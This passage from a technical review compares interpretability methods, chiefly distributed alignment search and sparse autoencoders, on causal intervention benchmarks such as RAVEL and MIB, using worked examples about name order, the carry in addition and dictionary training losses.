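Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. GPT-2 Small solves about 92 per cent of the problems, so they count changing 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage reduction in the lead can leave behaviour unchanged. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead in log-odds halves, but the model still outputs it. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of concern that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with this effect could together change the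 answer. The average lead in their experiment was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing 47 per cent of it is a real effect. But it rarely changes the answer, so this direction would correctly score very low on interchange intervention accuracy.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL, using a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues argue that a method with learned parameters needs many training examples and a separate test set. A direction trained on one pair can succeed just by making the model return the counterfactual answer, without isolating any intermediate variable.

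The residual-stream results matter most for the comparison with SAEs, since *RAVEL* and most of *MIB* intervene there. They are mostly reassuring, except that the DAS direction changed 74.8 per cent of answers, while swapping the whole vector changed only 54.8 per cent. The prompts differed only in the order of the names, so the whole-vector swap moved everything the activation contained about that order. A single direction cannot carry more information than the whole vector, so either the rest of the vector works against the change, or training found a direction with a larger effect than the model's own signal. Makelov and colleagues also used the model's weights to derive the direction that would most shift the attention of the heads that copy names. It changed 45.1 per cent of answers. Some of the trained direction's advantage may therefore reflect how well it controls the output, even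 where the model does hold the variable.

### Alignment without the linear restriction

DAS can only rotate activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation is replaced by an arbitrary invertible function φ. An intervention then applies φ to both activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ to return to the model's own activation space. They prove that a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

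- the set of possible inputs is countable
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output
- the order of steps in the algorithm can be matched to the order of layers
- the network solves the task.

Two-digit addition shows why these conditions are so permissive. Since 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 have different activations, φ can compute the carry for each problem and store it in a coordinate, even if the model never computes one. Swapping in the carry coordinate from 30 + 47 gives 17 + 25 with a carry of 0, which matches no real input. The inverse of φ can map this combination to any unused activation that makes the model output 32, and the third condition ensures that one exists.

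Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network. They therefore tested whether training could find such functions in practice. One three-layer network classified two pairs of vectors as alike if the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. Linear maps aligned the network with a step-by-step algorithm in early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly in every layer, and reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even when the network had random weights.

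The results were more extreme for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the indirect-object task. Yet non-linear maps aligned randomly initialised models of every size to an algorithm for solving it with 100 per cent accuracy. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had close to perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own and approached perfect only once the model was fully trained.

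This last comparison is evidence that linear DAS mostly depends on what the model has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies had also found above-chance results on random networks. A score of 60 or 70 per cent would be easier to interpret beside the score from the same search on a copy of the model with random weights.

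Flexible maps had low test accuracy when the training and test sets contained different names. None of the maps did much better than 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first input and uses it later. Additional experiments suggested that the network contained this information but the map was too small to extract it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it, and a map that fits the training data may not work on new inputs.

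### Places where more freedom does not help

Some of linear DAS's lead in *RAVEL* seems to depend on having seen the entities in training, but more than half of it remains on new entities. Multi-task DAS led multi-task masked neurons by 11.7 points on new prompts about familiar entities, and by 6.4 points on entities absent from training. The lead of ordinary DAS also shrank, from 7.5 points to 4.3.

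Wu and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 Small show that a larger search space does not automatically raise the score. They trained one direction at a time to represent the order of the names. The best direction reached an interchange accuracy of 70 per cent in the 768-dimensional residual stream at the last token, but only 4 per cent in the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP. They also joined the activations of 16 earlier tokens into one vector, at the layer before the one where the signal is clearest. This vector had 12,288 dimensions, 16 times as many as the residual stream at a single token, but a direction in it reached only 3 per cent.

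DAS also traced the signal to a plausible source. In the layer where the signal becomes clear, accuracy was 11 per cent on the block's input, 48 per cent on the output of its attention heads, and 69 per cent on the block's output. Leaving out either of two heads lowered accuracy more than leaving out any other, and an earlier study had already identified the same two by analysing the circuit component by component. DAS was trained only on the model's answers, so its agreement with that analysis is good evidence that it found part of the mechanism. But no single head gave an accuracy above zero, and those two together gave less than 20 per cent, which suggests that the signal is spread more widely than the earlier study implied.

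The carry in Gemma-2 provides another check. A 16-dimensional subspace of that model's activations has 36,608 degrees of freedom, but DAS reached only 35 per cent at its best layer, the same as replacing the whole vector. This does not settle whether Gemma-2 computes a carry, but it shows that a linear search cannot construct an effective intervention for every variable. An unrestricted non-linear map could in principle succeed here, so a failure by linear DAS is informative and its successes deserve more credit.

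### Non-linear training in the shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition based on *MIB*. One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part on causal variables with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that compresses every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also includes a small network with learned weights:

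h = GeLU(W_u x), x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
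| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |

Arad and colleagues report gains for facts about cities of 6 to 15 points at the best layer, well beyond the sampling error of a test with 1,000 examples. The three-point gain for the answer's position could easily be noise, since that test has only 50 questions. They warn that flexible transformations may learn the variable themselves, and they say the field needs more controls.

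Two details make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The extra network barely improved on the version with tanh alone, whereas more complex maps did better in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The version with tanh also did not improve results on the carry, where a method that could invent variables had room to gain. But neither result rules out the possibility for facts about cities, because the competition did not include a model with random weights.

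Arad and colleagues also write that the small network is active only during training. If so, the final swap in that version is still linear, and its higher scores would mean that ordinary DAS training often misses the best available subspace. The supervised scores in *MIB* would then underestimate what a linear subspace can do, and the true gap to SAEs would be larger than the gap measured in the benchmark. But the report also presents the gains as a success for non-linear features, so its account of what the intervention does at test time is not entirely clear.

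### Alignments that hold on part of the inputs

A direction can also represent a simpler variable that coincides with the intended one on many inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect this. They discard inputs that the model gets wrong and test swaps between pairs of the remaining inputs, both ways. They connect two inputs in a graph if both swaps give the predicted output, then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

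They demonstrated the method on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had fine-tuned to evaluate a logical formula:

answer = (A and B) or C

Each of A, B and C was true half the time, and the model answered 99.7 per cent of test cases correctly. At one position in the middle of the network, DAS found a subspace for the answer with an accuracy of 78 per cent. Swaps worked between two inputs where "A and B" was false, and between two where it was true, but often failed when it was true for only one of them. This pattern suggests that the failures weren't just due to a noisy representation of the answer.

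A subspace that holds only C would behave this way. If "A and B" is false for both inputs, the answer is simply C, so swapping C is the same as swapping the answer. If "A and B" is true for both, the answer is true whatever the swap does, so success in this group reveals nothing about the subspace. Between the groups, swapping C gives the predicted answer only if the counterfactual's C is true, which is half the time. Since "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, two random inputs belong to the same group 62.5 per cent of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore

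0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.81

which is close to the 78 per cent that Li and colleagues observed. Almost all of that score is compatible with a subspace that does not represent the answer at all. When they added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at another position.

In *MIB*, DAS reaches an intermediate score of 65 per cent for the carry in Llama-3.1. This could mean that the model represents the carry imprecisely, or that it represents something narrower that matches the carry for some digits. A partial match would still be structure in the model, not something that training the intervention had added, but it would weaken any claim that DAS has located the carry and an SAE has not. Grouping the addition problems by which swaps succeed would help to distinguish these explanations. SAEs could help with this, because Li and colleagues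 found that a classifier using SAE latents could predict which group an input belonged to.

### The part of the lead that survives

Linear DAS keeps an advantage on new inputs, including unseen entities in *RAVEL*. On the school science questions in *MIB*, which have 1,188 examples in each test set, DAS leads masked SAE latents by 17 or 18 points for the answer's position. Memorised training pairs cannot explain a lead of that size on new questions. Dormant pathways probably don't explain most of it either, since they were most damaging inside an MLP, where they hardly changed any answers.

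There is weaker evidence that DAS finds the exact directions the model uses. DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, and in GPT-2 Small this produced a larger effect than replacing the entire activation. Such optimisation could account for a few points of DAS's lead over other methods. Measuring how many would require running the same search on random networks and comparing the trained directions with ones derived from the model's weights, as Makelov and colleagues did for a single variable.

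## Variables chosen by people and features the model uses

Every score so far measures how well a method controls a variable that a person wrote down before the test. A defender of sparse dictionaries can object that a language model may work with different quantities, and that an SAE may have found those instead. A low score would then mean that the benchmark's vocabulary does not fit the model, and would be no evidence against the dictionary. This defence combines four claims, and each needs its own support:

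1. A model can solve a task with quantities that do not appear in a person's account of it.
2. This happens in the tasks where SAEs score badly.
3. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations finds the quantities that the model uses.
4. A dictionary of those quantities can still lose to DAS on a person's variable.

An invented example establishes the last claim. Suppose a model stores a film's humour and suspense along two perpendicular directions, and an SAE has one latent for each. Later layers recommend the film if the two values add up to more than 4, and call it a comedy if humour is larger and a thriller otherwise. The base film has humour 2 and suspense 0, so the model calls it a comedy and does not recommend it. The counterfactual film has humour 2 and suspense 4, so the model calls it a thriller and recommends it.

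If the benchmark's variable is "recommended", a correct swap should produce a recommended comedy. Swapping the humour latent changes nothing, and any mask that includes the suspense latent turns the film into a thriller. DAS can swap along the diagonal, which adds 2 to both values and produces the intended recommended comedy, with humour 4 and suspense 2. DAS therefore scores higher, even though the dictionary perfectly describes what the model stores. DAS succeeds only because later layers add the two values, so the variable a person chose is also part of the model's computation.

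### Accounts of addition without a carry

Addition is the clearest case of a possible mismatch, because no method controlled the carry well in *MIB*. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or only a non-linear one. They also note that Llama-3.1, which had slightly better scores, tokenizes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

A later study had even less success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined Olmo-3-7B at two stages of training while it wrote out its working. Linear classifiers could predict the carry from the activations. Dalton then used a variant of DAS on 64 new pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change only one digit. This intervention gave the predicted answer for one pair at the earlier stage and eight at the later one.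 Replacing the whole activation at eight tokens never produced that answer. Dalton concludes that these failures do not show whether the carry is the wrong variable or the intervention used the wrong place or form.

Several studies propose other ways models might add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around an axis. They propose that the models combine the helices of two numbers into a helix for the answer, and support this with causal interventions. The circular part can be pictured as a clock face with 100 marks, where 17 sits at 61.2 degrees and 25 at 90 degrees. Adding the angles gives 151.2 degrees, the position of 42, without a carry.

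Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue that Qwen3-4B computes a continuous version of the carry, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = Σ rⱼ / 10ʲ

Here rⱼ is the sum of the digits j columns to the right. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the ordinary carry of 1. In sums of three ten-digit numbers, activations in the last layer varied smoothly with Φ. Errors clustered where a small disturbance could push Φ past a whole number. This evidence comes from classifiers, plots of the activations and the pattern of errors. It does not include interchange interventions on Φ.

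*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes another account, which came from a sparse dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to trace the sum 36 + 59 through a model. One active unit represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, and another represented a units digit of 5. Together they give 95. Dalton considers these results suggestive but not definitive.

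These accounts make different predictions for the earlier test, where the base is 17 + 25, the counterfactual is 30 + 47, and the carry model predicts 32.

| Account | What the model holds for 17 + 25 | Answer after swapping in the value from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | A carry of 1 | 32 |
| Carry potential | A potential of 1.2 | 32, because 0.7 rounds down to 0 |
| Clock face | A total at mark 42 | 77 |
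| Rough total and units digit | "About 40" and "ends in 2" | 82, if only the rough total moves |

If a model adds by the clock face or by a rough total, it has no single quantity that we could swap to get 32, so every method should do badly. If it uses a carry potential, DAS should succeed wherever the potential lies along a direction, so a low score there would have some other cause.

None of this explains a gap between the methods. If a model has no carry variable, DAS should fail too, as it did in Gemma-2. The defence requires variables on which DAS succeeds and SAE latents fail, and the position of the correct answer is a better example than the carry.

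Whether a model learns an explicit carry may also depend on its training. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication developed one when the format put a space before each digit of the answer. The paper attributes the lack of an explicit carry in large pretrained models to their training data, which never required them to learn a systematic carry.

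### Rough cues for comparing quantities

Researchers can also test two sets of human-chosen variables against each other. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The obvious causal model converts both lengths to one unit and compares them. A rival account uses two rough cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. The cues conflict here, because 110 is more than 1.2 but a centimetre is less than a metre. They conflict in the same way for 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the other answer is correct, so a language model that used only the direction of each cue would get one of the two questions wrong.

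Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. The table gives the share of variance that each set of predictors explained on new comparisons of metric lengths.

| Predictors | All comparisons | Nearly equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference, on a log scale | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
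| Direction of the two cues | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the rough cues considered | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The last column exaggerates the contrast because the true difference hardly varies when the lengths are nearly equal. But the cues also did better across all comparisons, and intervening on subspaces aligned with the cues shifted the model's answers in the expected direction.

This is good evidence that a sensible human account can use the wrong variables. However, Sasaki and colleagues listed the better variables themselves rather than taking them from a dictionary. A mismatch between the variables people choose and the features the model uses is therefore a reason to test more causal models, and does not by itself favour unsupervised features.

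### Attributes that DAS could not separate

In *RAVEL*, even multi-task DAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though it did separate language from continent. In the two failed cases, the attributes people chose may not match the features the model uses. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. For example, if the model looked up a city's language from its country, changing the country would necessarily change the language. The model might likewise store a city's region and derive both coordinates from it.

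The trouble that all five supervised methods had with these pairs seems to support this reading. But each of those methods swaps a subspace and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Suppose later layers read latitude and longitude along two directions that lie 60 degrees apart in one plane. To leave longitude alone, a one-direction swap must move the activation perpendicular to the longitude direction. It then changes the latitude reading by

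Δlat − ½Δlong

where Δlat and Δlong are the differences between the two cities' readings. If both differences are 40, latitude rises by only 20. The model represents the two coordinates separately in this example, but the swap cannot separate them.

An SAE latent has separate encoder and decoder directions, so it could read latitude and write in a direction that leaves longitude unchanged. A good dictionary might therefore beat DAS on pairs like this. The SAE in *RAVEL* showed no such advantage in its overall score, though poor selection of latents could have hidden one.

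### Concepts that people have no word for

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines form different concepts. One example is the chess program AlphaZero. Earlier researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to chess experts, and taught these concepts to four leading grandmasters. Other studies had found correlates of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess engines. Both familiar and unfamiliar concepts can apparently be useful for describing such programs.

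Hewitt and colleagues also warn against confirmation bias. Researchers once named a unit the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with sentiment, but the name makes it easy to overlook how the unit differs from what people mean by sentiment. The same risk exists for a DAS subspace that an experimenter has labelled "carry" and for SAE latents, which researchers usually describe in ordinary words.

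Mueller and colleagues cite the paper by Hewitt and colleagues when they caution that a model's concepts may not relate to a person's. The paper supports the first claim of the defence, but Hewitt and colleagues do not recommend dictionaries as the remedy. They expect an unlimited number of concepts, and doubt that a complete map of features would make a model understandable. They compare such a map to the complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system, which has not been enough to understand the worm.

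They propose coining new words instead. In one experiment, they had Gemma score its own responses, then trained the embedding of a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for answers requested to be extremely "good" in the new sense, compared with 3.2 for answers requested to be extremely not "good". The effect is modest, but the new word captured something about the model's own standard, using labels the model supplied. Supervision can therefore also help find a concept that no person defined.

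### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are less effective for acting on known concepts but especially useful for discovering unknown ones. They do not claim that SAEs should win the existing benchmarks. In detection and steering, the method has to act on a concept the researcher has named, while in discovery the researcher has a question and wants a list of concepts that might answer it.

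*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, draws partly on a study of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They added SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard ones and used whichever did best on validation data. Adding the SAE-based classifiers gave no advantage, even when training data were scarce, labels were wrong or the test texts came from a different source.

The evidence in favor of sparse dictionaries comes from open-ended questions. To learn which concepts in news headlines predict readers' engagement, researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected latents that predicted engagement and described them in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it".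 Units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the next line began, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme, and interventions supported this. The researchers could not have distinguished planning from improvisation using only a unit for animals in general.

Unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for interchange interventions. For example, a latent that misses a fifth of the headlines that mention protests can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests affect engagement, and the researcher can check this by labelling the headlines directly. In an interchange intervention, the missed cases would lower the score.

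However, the main result concerns patterns in text and does not show which concepts a language model uses to produce its answers. Part of the SAE's advantage may also be convenience. Subhash and Josh found latents that exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts ended with full stops more often. A standard classifier revealed the same flaw once they analysed it properly, but the SAE made it easier to see. They suspect that the standard approach would miss some of a dataset's less important patterns.

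One reader of their post argued that even a perfect SAE could classify less accurately than a standard classifier, because the classifier can combine many weakly related features when the model has no single feature for the target. Another thought the results were consistent with SAEs capturing "the model's ontology and not the things we want".

### Whether reconstruction finds the model's own units

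That last possibility requires SAEs to recover the model's own features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, with suitably distinct directions. If all combinations of K features occur and their strengths vary freely, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features each. A shorter dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. For example, if one feature for "a tree beside a pavement" replaces the separate feature for a tree, a scene with both takes fewer features to describe, but a tree on its own takes more.

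The four cities from earlier do not meet these conditions. Their continents and languages do not vary in strength, so the dictionary with one latent per city could be both exact and sparser. Many facts that researchers want to swap are also all-or-nothing.

Experiments on two embedding models partly support the theory. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes tested. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features reappeared in SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components. But agreement between dictionaries does not show that a model computes with their features. An embedding model's vector is its final output, so there are no later layers in which to test this.

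The results for neurons are harder to reconcile with the defence. Nobody designed neurons around human variables either, so an unsuitable choice of variables should lower their scores too. Yet neurons match or beat SAE latents on most variables in *MIB* when both use the same learned mask. Information lost in reconstruction or the difficulty of training masks over latents could explain this, but neither explanation depends on the benchmark's choice of variables.

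DAS's success with the answer position on unseen science questions is also evidence that later layers depend on something that acts as the position, even if the model assembles it from smaller units. A description in terms of those units could be correct too. In the carry-potential account of addition, for example, replacing a potential of 1.2 with 0.7 also changes the carry from 1 to 0. The potential contains more detail, but the carry still correctly describes what the swap changes.

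### Predictions that would favour the defence

Support would be stronger if researchers could use latents to predict how interventions affect behaviour that nobody had specified when choosing the latents. They could pick latents at random, record what each should change based on the texts that activate it, and only then choose the tasks and intervene. They could do the same with neurons, principal components and dictionaries with partly random directions. If SAE latents gave the most accurate predictions, they would have captured something about the model that scores on variables chosen by people miss. Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent had inconsistent effects in different contexts, which suggests otherwise.

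Addition allows a more direct test, in which the causal model is built from the dictionary's features. If a model combines a rough total with a units digit, swapping the rough total of 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 82. Researchers could train masks over SAE latents and DAS subspaces for the rough total, the units digit and the carry, all in the same model. If the latents matched DAS on the rough total and the units digit but trailed it on the carry, the choice of variables would explain part of the gap. If DAS led by the same margin on all three, using variables drawn from the dictionary would not have helped the SAE.

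## Training dictionaries on the model's behaviour

Researchers can reduce the mismatch between a dictionary and a causal model by building the causal model from the dictionary's features, as in the addition test, or by changing the loss used to train the dictionary. The table orders the alternatives by how much they use the model's behaviour, and includes DAS for comparison.

| Method | Information about behaviour used in training | Main test by intervention |
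|---|---|---|
| Reweighted SAE | None | None |
| Jacobian SAE | How one MLP block's outputs respond to its inputs | None |
| Gradient SAE | Which directions affect the next-token loss | Steering |
| End-to-end SAE | The model's whole output distribution | Interchange |
| SAE with a causal loss | Outputs after mixing the latents of two tokens | Fixing a latent's value |
| DAS | The correct answer after each swap | Interchange |

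### Variance, connections and gradients

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse how superposition distorts an SAE's latents. In one of their examples, two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 write to the same neuron with opposite signs. The neuron holds 0.2, and the SAE recovers values of 0.2 and 0. They prove that such errors disappear if the features are extremely sparse, because two features are then almost never active together. For less sparse features, they propose the loss

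‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

where Γ multiplies each entry of the error by its own weight. The weights should be smaller for entries that mix many features. Since nobody knows which entries those are, Cui and colleagues use variance as a stand-in and give more weight where it is high.

On Pythia-160M, the new loss raised the auto-interpretability score, which measures how accurately a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description of it, by 3.8 points on average over the model's 12 layers. The main experiments do not include interchange interventions, and there is no particular reason to expect the loss to improve them. With a weight of γ, the gain from learning a feature changes from p(a² − λ) to p(γ²a² − λ). The earlier task variable had a size of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.4. If it lay in a low-variance entry with a weight of 0.5, the bracketed term would fall from 0.24 to −0.24, and the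 SAE would reach a lower loss by omitting the variable.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, bring in part of the model's computation. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output, and add a penalty on the connections between the two sets of latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, k is the number of active latents in each SAE, and Jᵢⱼ measures how much output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. The penalty favours dictionaries in which each output latent depends on few input latents. With 32,000 latents on each side, a batch of 1,000 tokens has about a trillion possible connections, but only those between active latents count. With k = 32, that leaves at most 1,024 per token, and training a pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary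 SAE.

In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the connections became much sparser, while reconstruction worsened only slightly. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the method detects something the models learned. Farnik and colleagues do not list interchange accuracy among their main findings.

They mention feature absorption as a sign that ordinary SAEs fail to reflect a model's computation, but sparse connections do not necessarily prevent it. Suppose an MLP copies the Europe and France directions of the earlier example to two new perpendicular directions. If both SAEs keep Europe and France separate, Paris has two connections of strength 1, for a total of 2. If both SAEs absorb Europe into France, the only connection is between the two France latents and the total is 1, so the Jacobian penalty favours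 absorption in this case.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use gradients from the model's own next-token loss. They found that the effect of a disturbance of fixed size can vary by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction, a difference that squared error ignores. Their gradient SAE still minimises reconstruction error, but it chooses its k active latents by the largest values of

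zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ·∇L|)

where zᵢ is the latent's value before selection, dᵢ its decoder direction and ∇L the gradient of the model's loss. They set β to 100,000. If one latent has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.00001 along its direction, its score is 4. A latent with a value of only 0.5 but a gradient of 0.0001 scores 5.5 and takes precedence. Small features that matter to the output therefore have a better chance of a latent.

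On GPT-2 Small, reconstructions from gradient SAEs damaged the model's predictions slightly less than those from ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. Steering improved much more. Adding a latent's direction raised the probability of its associated tokens over five times as much on average, mainly because fewer latents had no effect. Olmo and colleagues chose the associated tokens by passing each direction through the output layer, so the test measures control over individual tokens rather than over a variable such as the position of an answer.

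The gradient depends on the text that follows, so the gradient SAE's encoder needs the next token before it can choose the latents. In an interchange test, if the experimenter supplied the counterfactual's correct answer as that token, the choice of latents could itself reveal the answer. Using the model's own prediction instead would be fairer, but the gradient SAE would still have information that a DAS subspace does not use when it reads an activation.

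### Matching the model's outputs

End-to-end SAEs make the output the target of training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, run the frozen model to the end and minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

where y is the original distribution over next tokens and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty on the latents' values.

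This changes which features are worth learning. Suppose leaving out a feature raises the KL term by g whenever the feature appears, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Learning a feature that appears with frequency p then lowers the loss by p(g − λ) on average, which depends on the feature's effect on the output instead of its squared length. Because the gain still depends on frequency, the rare variable in the earlier example, worth 0.0005 bits on average, would count for half as much as a formatting cue worth 0.1 bits on one token in 100. End-to-end training could help the dictionary learn small task variables, but not necessarily rare ones.

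Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with an end-to-end SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Each raised the model's loss by about 0.145, from an original loss of 3.139. The ordinary SAE used 69 active latents per token on average, and the end-to-end SAE used 28. Automatic descriptions of the latents showed no loss of interpretability, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

But end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds had quite different features, and their reconstructions produced activations in later layers that were far from the original ones. Apparently, many dictionaries can yield similar outputs through different intermediate activations. Part of this ambiguity exists in every large dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that several sparse combinations of latents can represent one activation equally well, even when the decoder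 directions are fixed.

Braun and colleagues therefore added a term for squared error in all later layers:

(β/(L − l)) Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, and aₖ and âₖ are the activations at a later layer k before and after the replacement. This made features similar across seeds and brought later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE does. At layer 6, the combined version used 37 active latents per token and raised the loss by 0.125.

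The interchange evidence for these methods is less favourable. Chaudhary and Geiger found that end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 Small scored well below masked neurons. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that fully end-to-end SAEs for Gemma-2 2B did notably worse on the *RAVEL* test than SAEs trained for reconstruction, despite a similar effect on the model's loss.

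Karvonen suspects that the text order is the cause. End-to-end training needs whole passages, so it cannot shuffle activations from different texts, and neighbouring tokens in a batch resemble one another. But the reconstruction-trained SAEs in this comparison used the same text in the same order, so the order could explain the difference only if it harms end-to-end training more. In a separate test on fine-tuning, increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 had little effect.

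Karvonen's main proposal is to train an SAE for reconstruction and add the output loss only at the end. The final stage uses 25 million tokens, 0.5 to 10 per cent of a typical training budget, and minimises

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

with α reset for each batch so that the two terms are equal in size. This closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap between the model's loss with reconstructions and its original loss. A very restricted update, which could change the SAE's weight matrices only by matrices of rank 2, achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the damage that ordinary SAEs do to a model's predictions therefore seems to have a simple correction that leaves most of the dictionary's organisation alone.

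The *RAVEL* score rose substantially for SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty and fell for those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Karvonen suggests that the standard SAEs had more room to improve because their penalty makes latents underestimate features, as in the earlier example where a latent captured only two-thirds of a feature. Correcting this would help a swap move more of the target variable, but not if the latents combined the wrong attributes.

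*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model around it. This is less useful for localisation, because any variable found afterwards belongs to the altered model.

### Two dictionaries with the same output loss

An output loss compares the model's original output with its output when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations, on one text at a time. It therefore never tests an interchange intervention, which combines latents from two texts. As a result, two dictionaries can have equal output losses but different interchange accuracy.

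Suppose a model completes sentences about dogs with a form of the verb "walk". Its activation contains a unit vector u if the sentence is in the past tense and a perpendicular unit vector v if the subject is plural. In the past tense, the subject's number doesn't affect the model's output, because English uses "walked" for both singular and plural subjects. We assume that nothing later in the text depends on the number either.

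The complete dictionary has a past latent that reads and writes u and a plural latent that reads and writes v. The reduced dictionary has the same past latent, but its plural latent reads along v − u and writes v, so that latent does not activate in the past tense.

| Prompt | Original activation | Complete dictionary | Reduced dictionary | Next word in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day the dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | walks |
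| Every day the dogs | v | v | v | walk |
| Yesterday the dog | u | u | u | walked |
| Yesterday the dogs | u + v | u + v | u | walked |

Both dictionaries preserve the model's output on every prompt, so their output loss is zero. With "Every day the dog" as the base and "Yesterday the dogs" as the counterfactual, swapping only the number should give "walk", since the subject becomes plural and the tense stays present. In the complete dictionary, swapping the plural latent adds v and gives "walk". In the reduced dictionary, the plural latent is inactive on both prompts, so the model still outputs "walks" after the swap. Swapping the past latent as well gives "walked". Restoring the base's reconstruction error changes neither result, because that error is zero.

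Swapping the plural latent gives the right answer on all 16 ordered pairs of prompts (including each prompt paired with itself) with the complete dictionary, and on 14 with the reduced one. On the 8 pairs whose base is in the present tense, where number affects the answer, the reduced dictionary gets 6 right, and no mask over its latents does better.

The reduced dictionary would have the lower loss in end-to-end training, because its latents sum to 0.75 per prompt on average, compared with 1 for the complete dictionary. In ordinary reconstruction training, the complete dictionary would have the lower loss as long as the sparsity penalty is below 1, because the reduced one misses v on a quarter of the prompts. Training on an output loss can therefore make a dictionary worse for interchange interventions, by removing information that the model represents but does not need on the current text.

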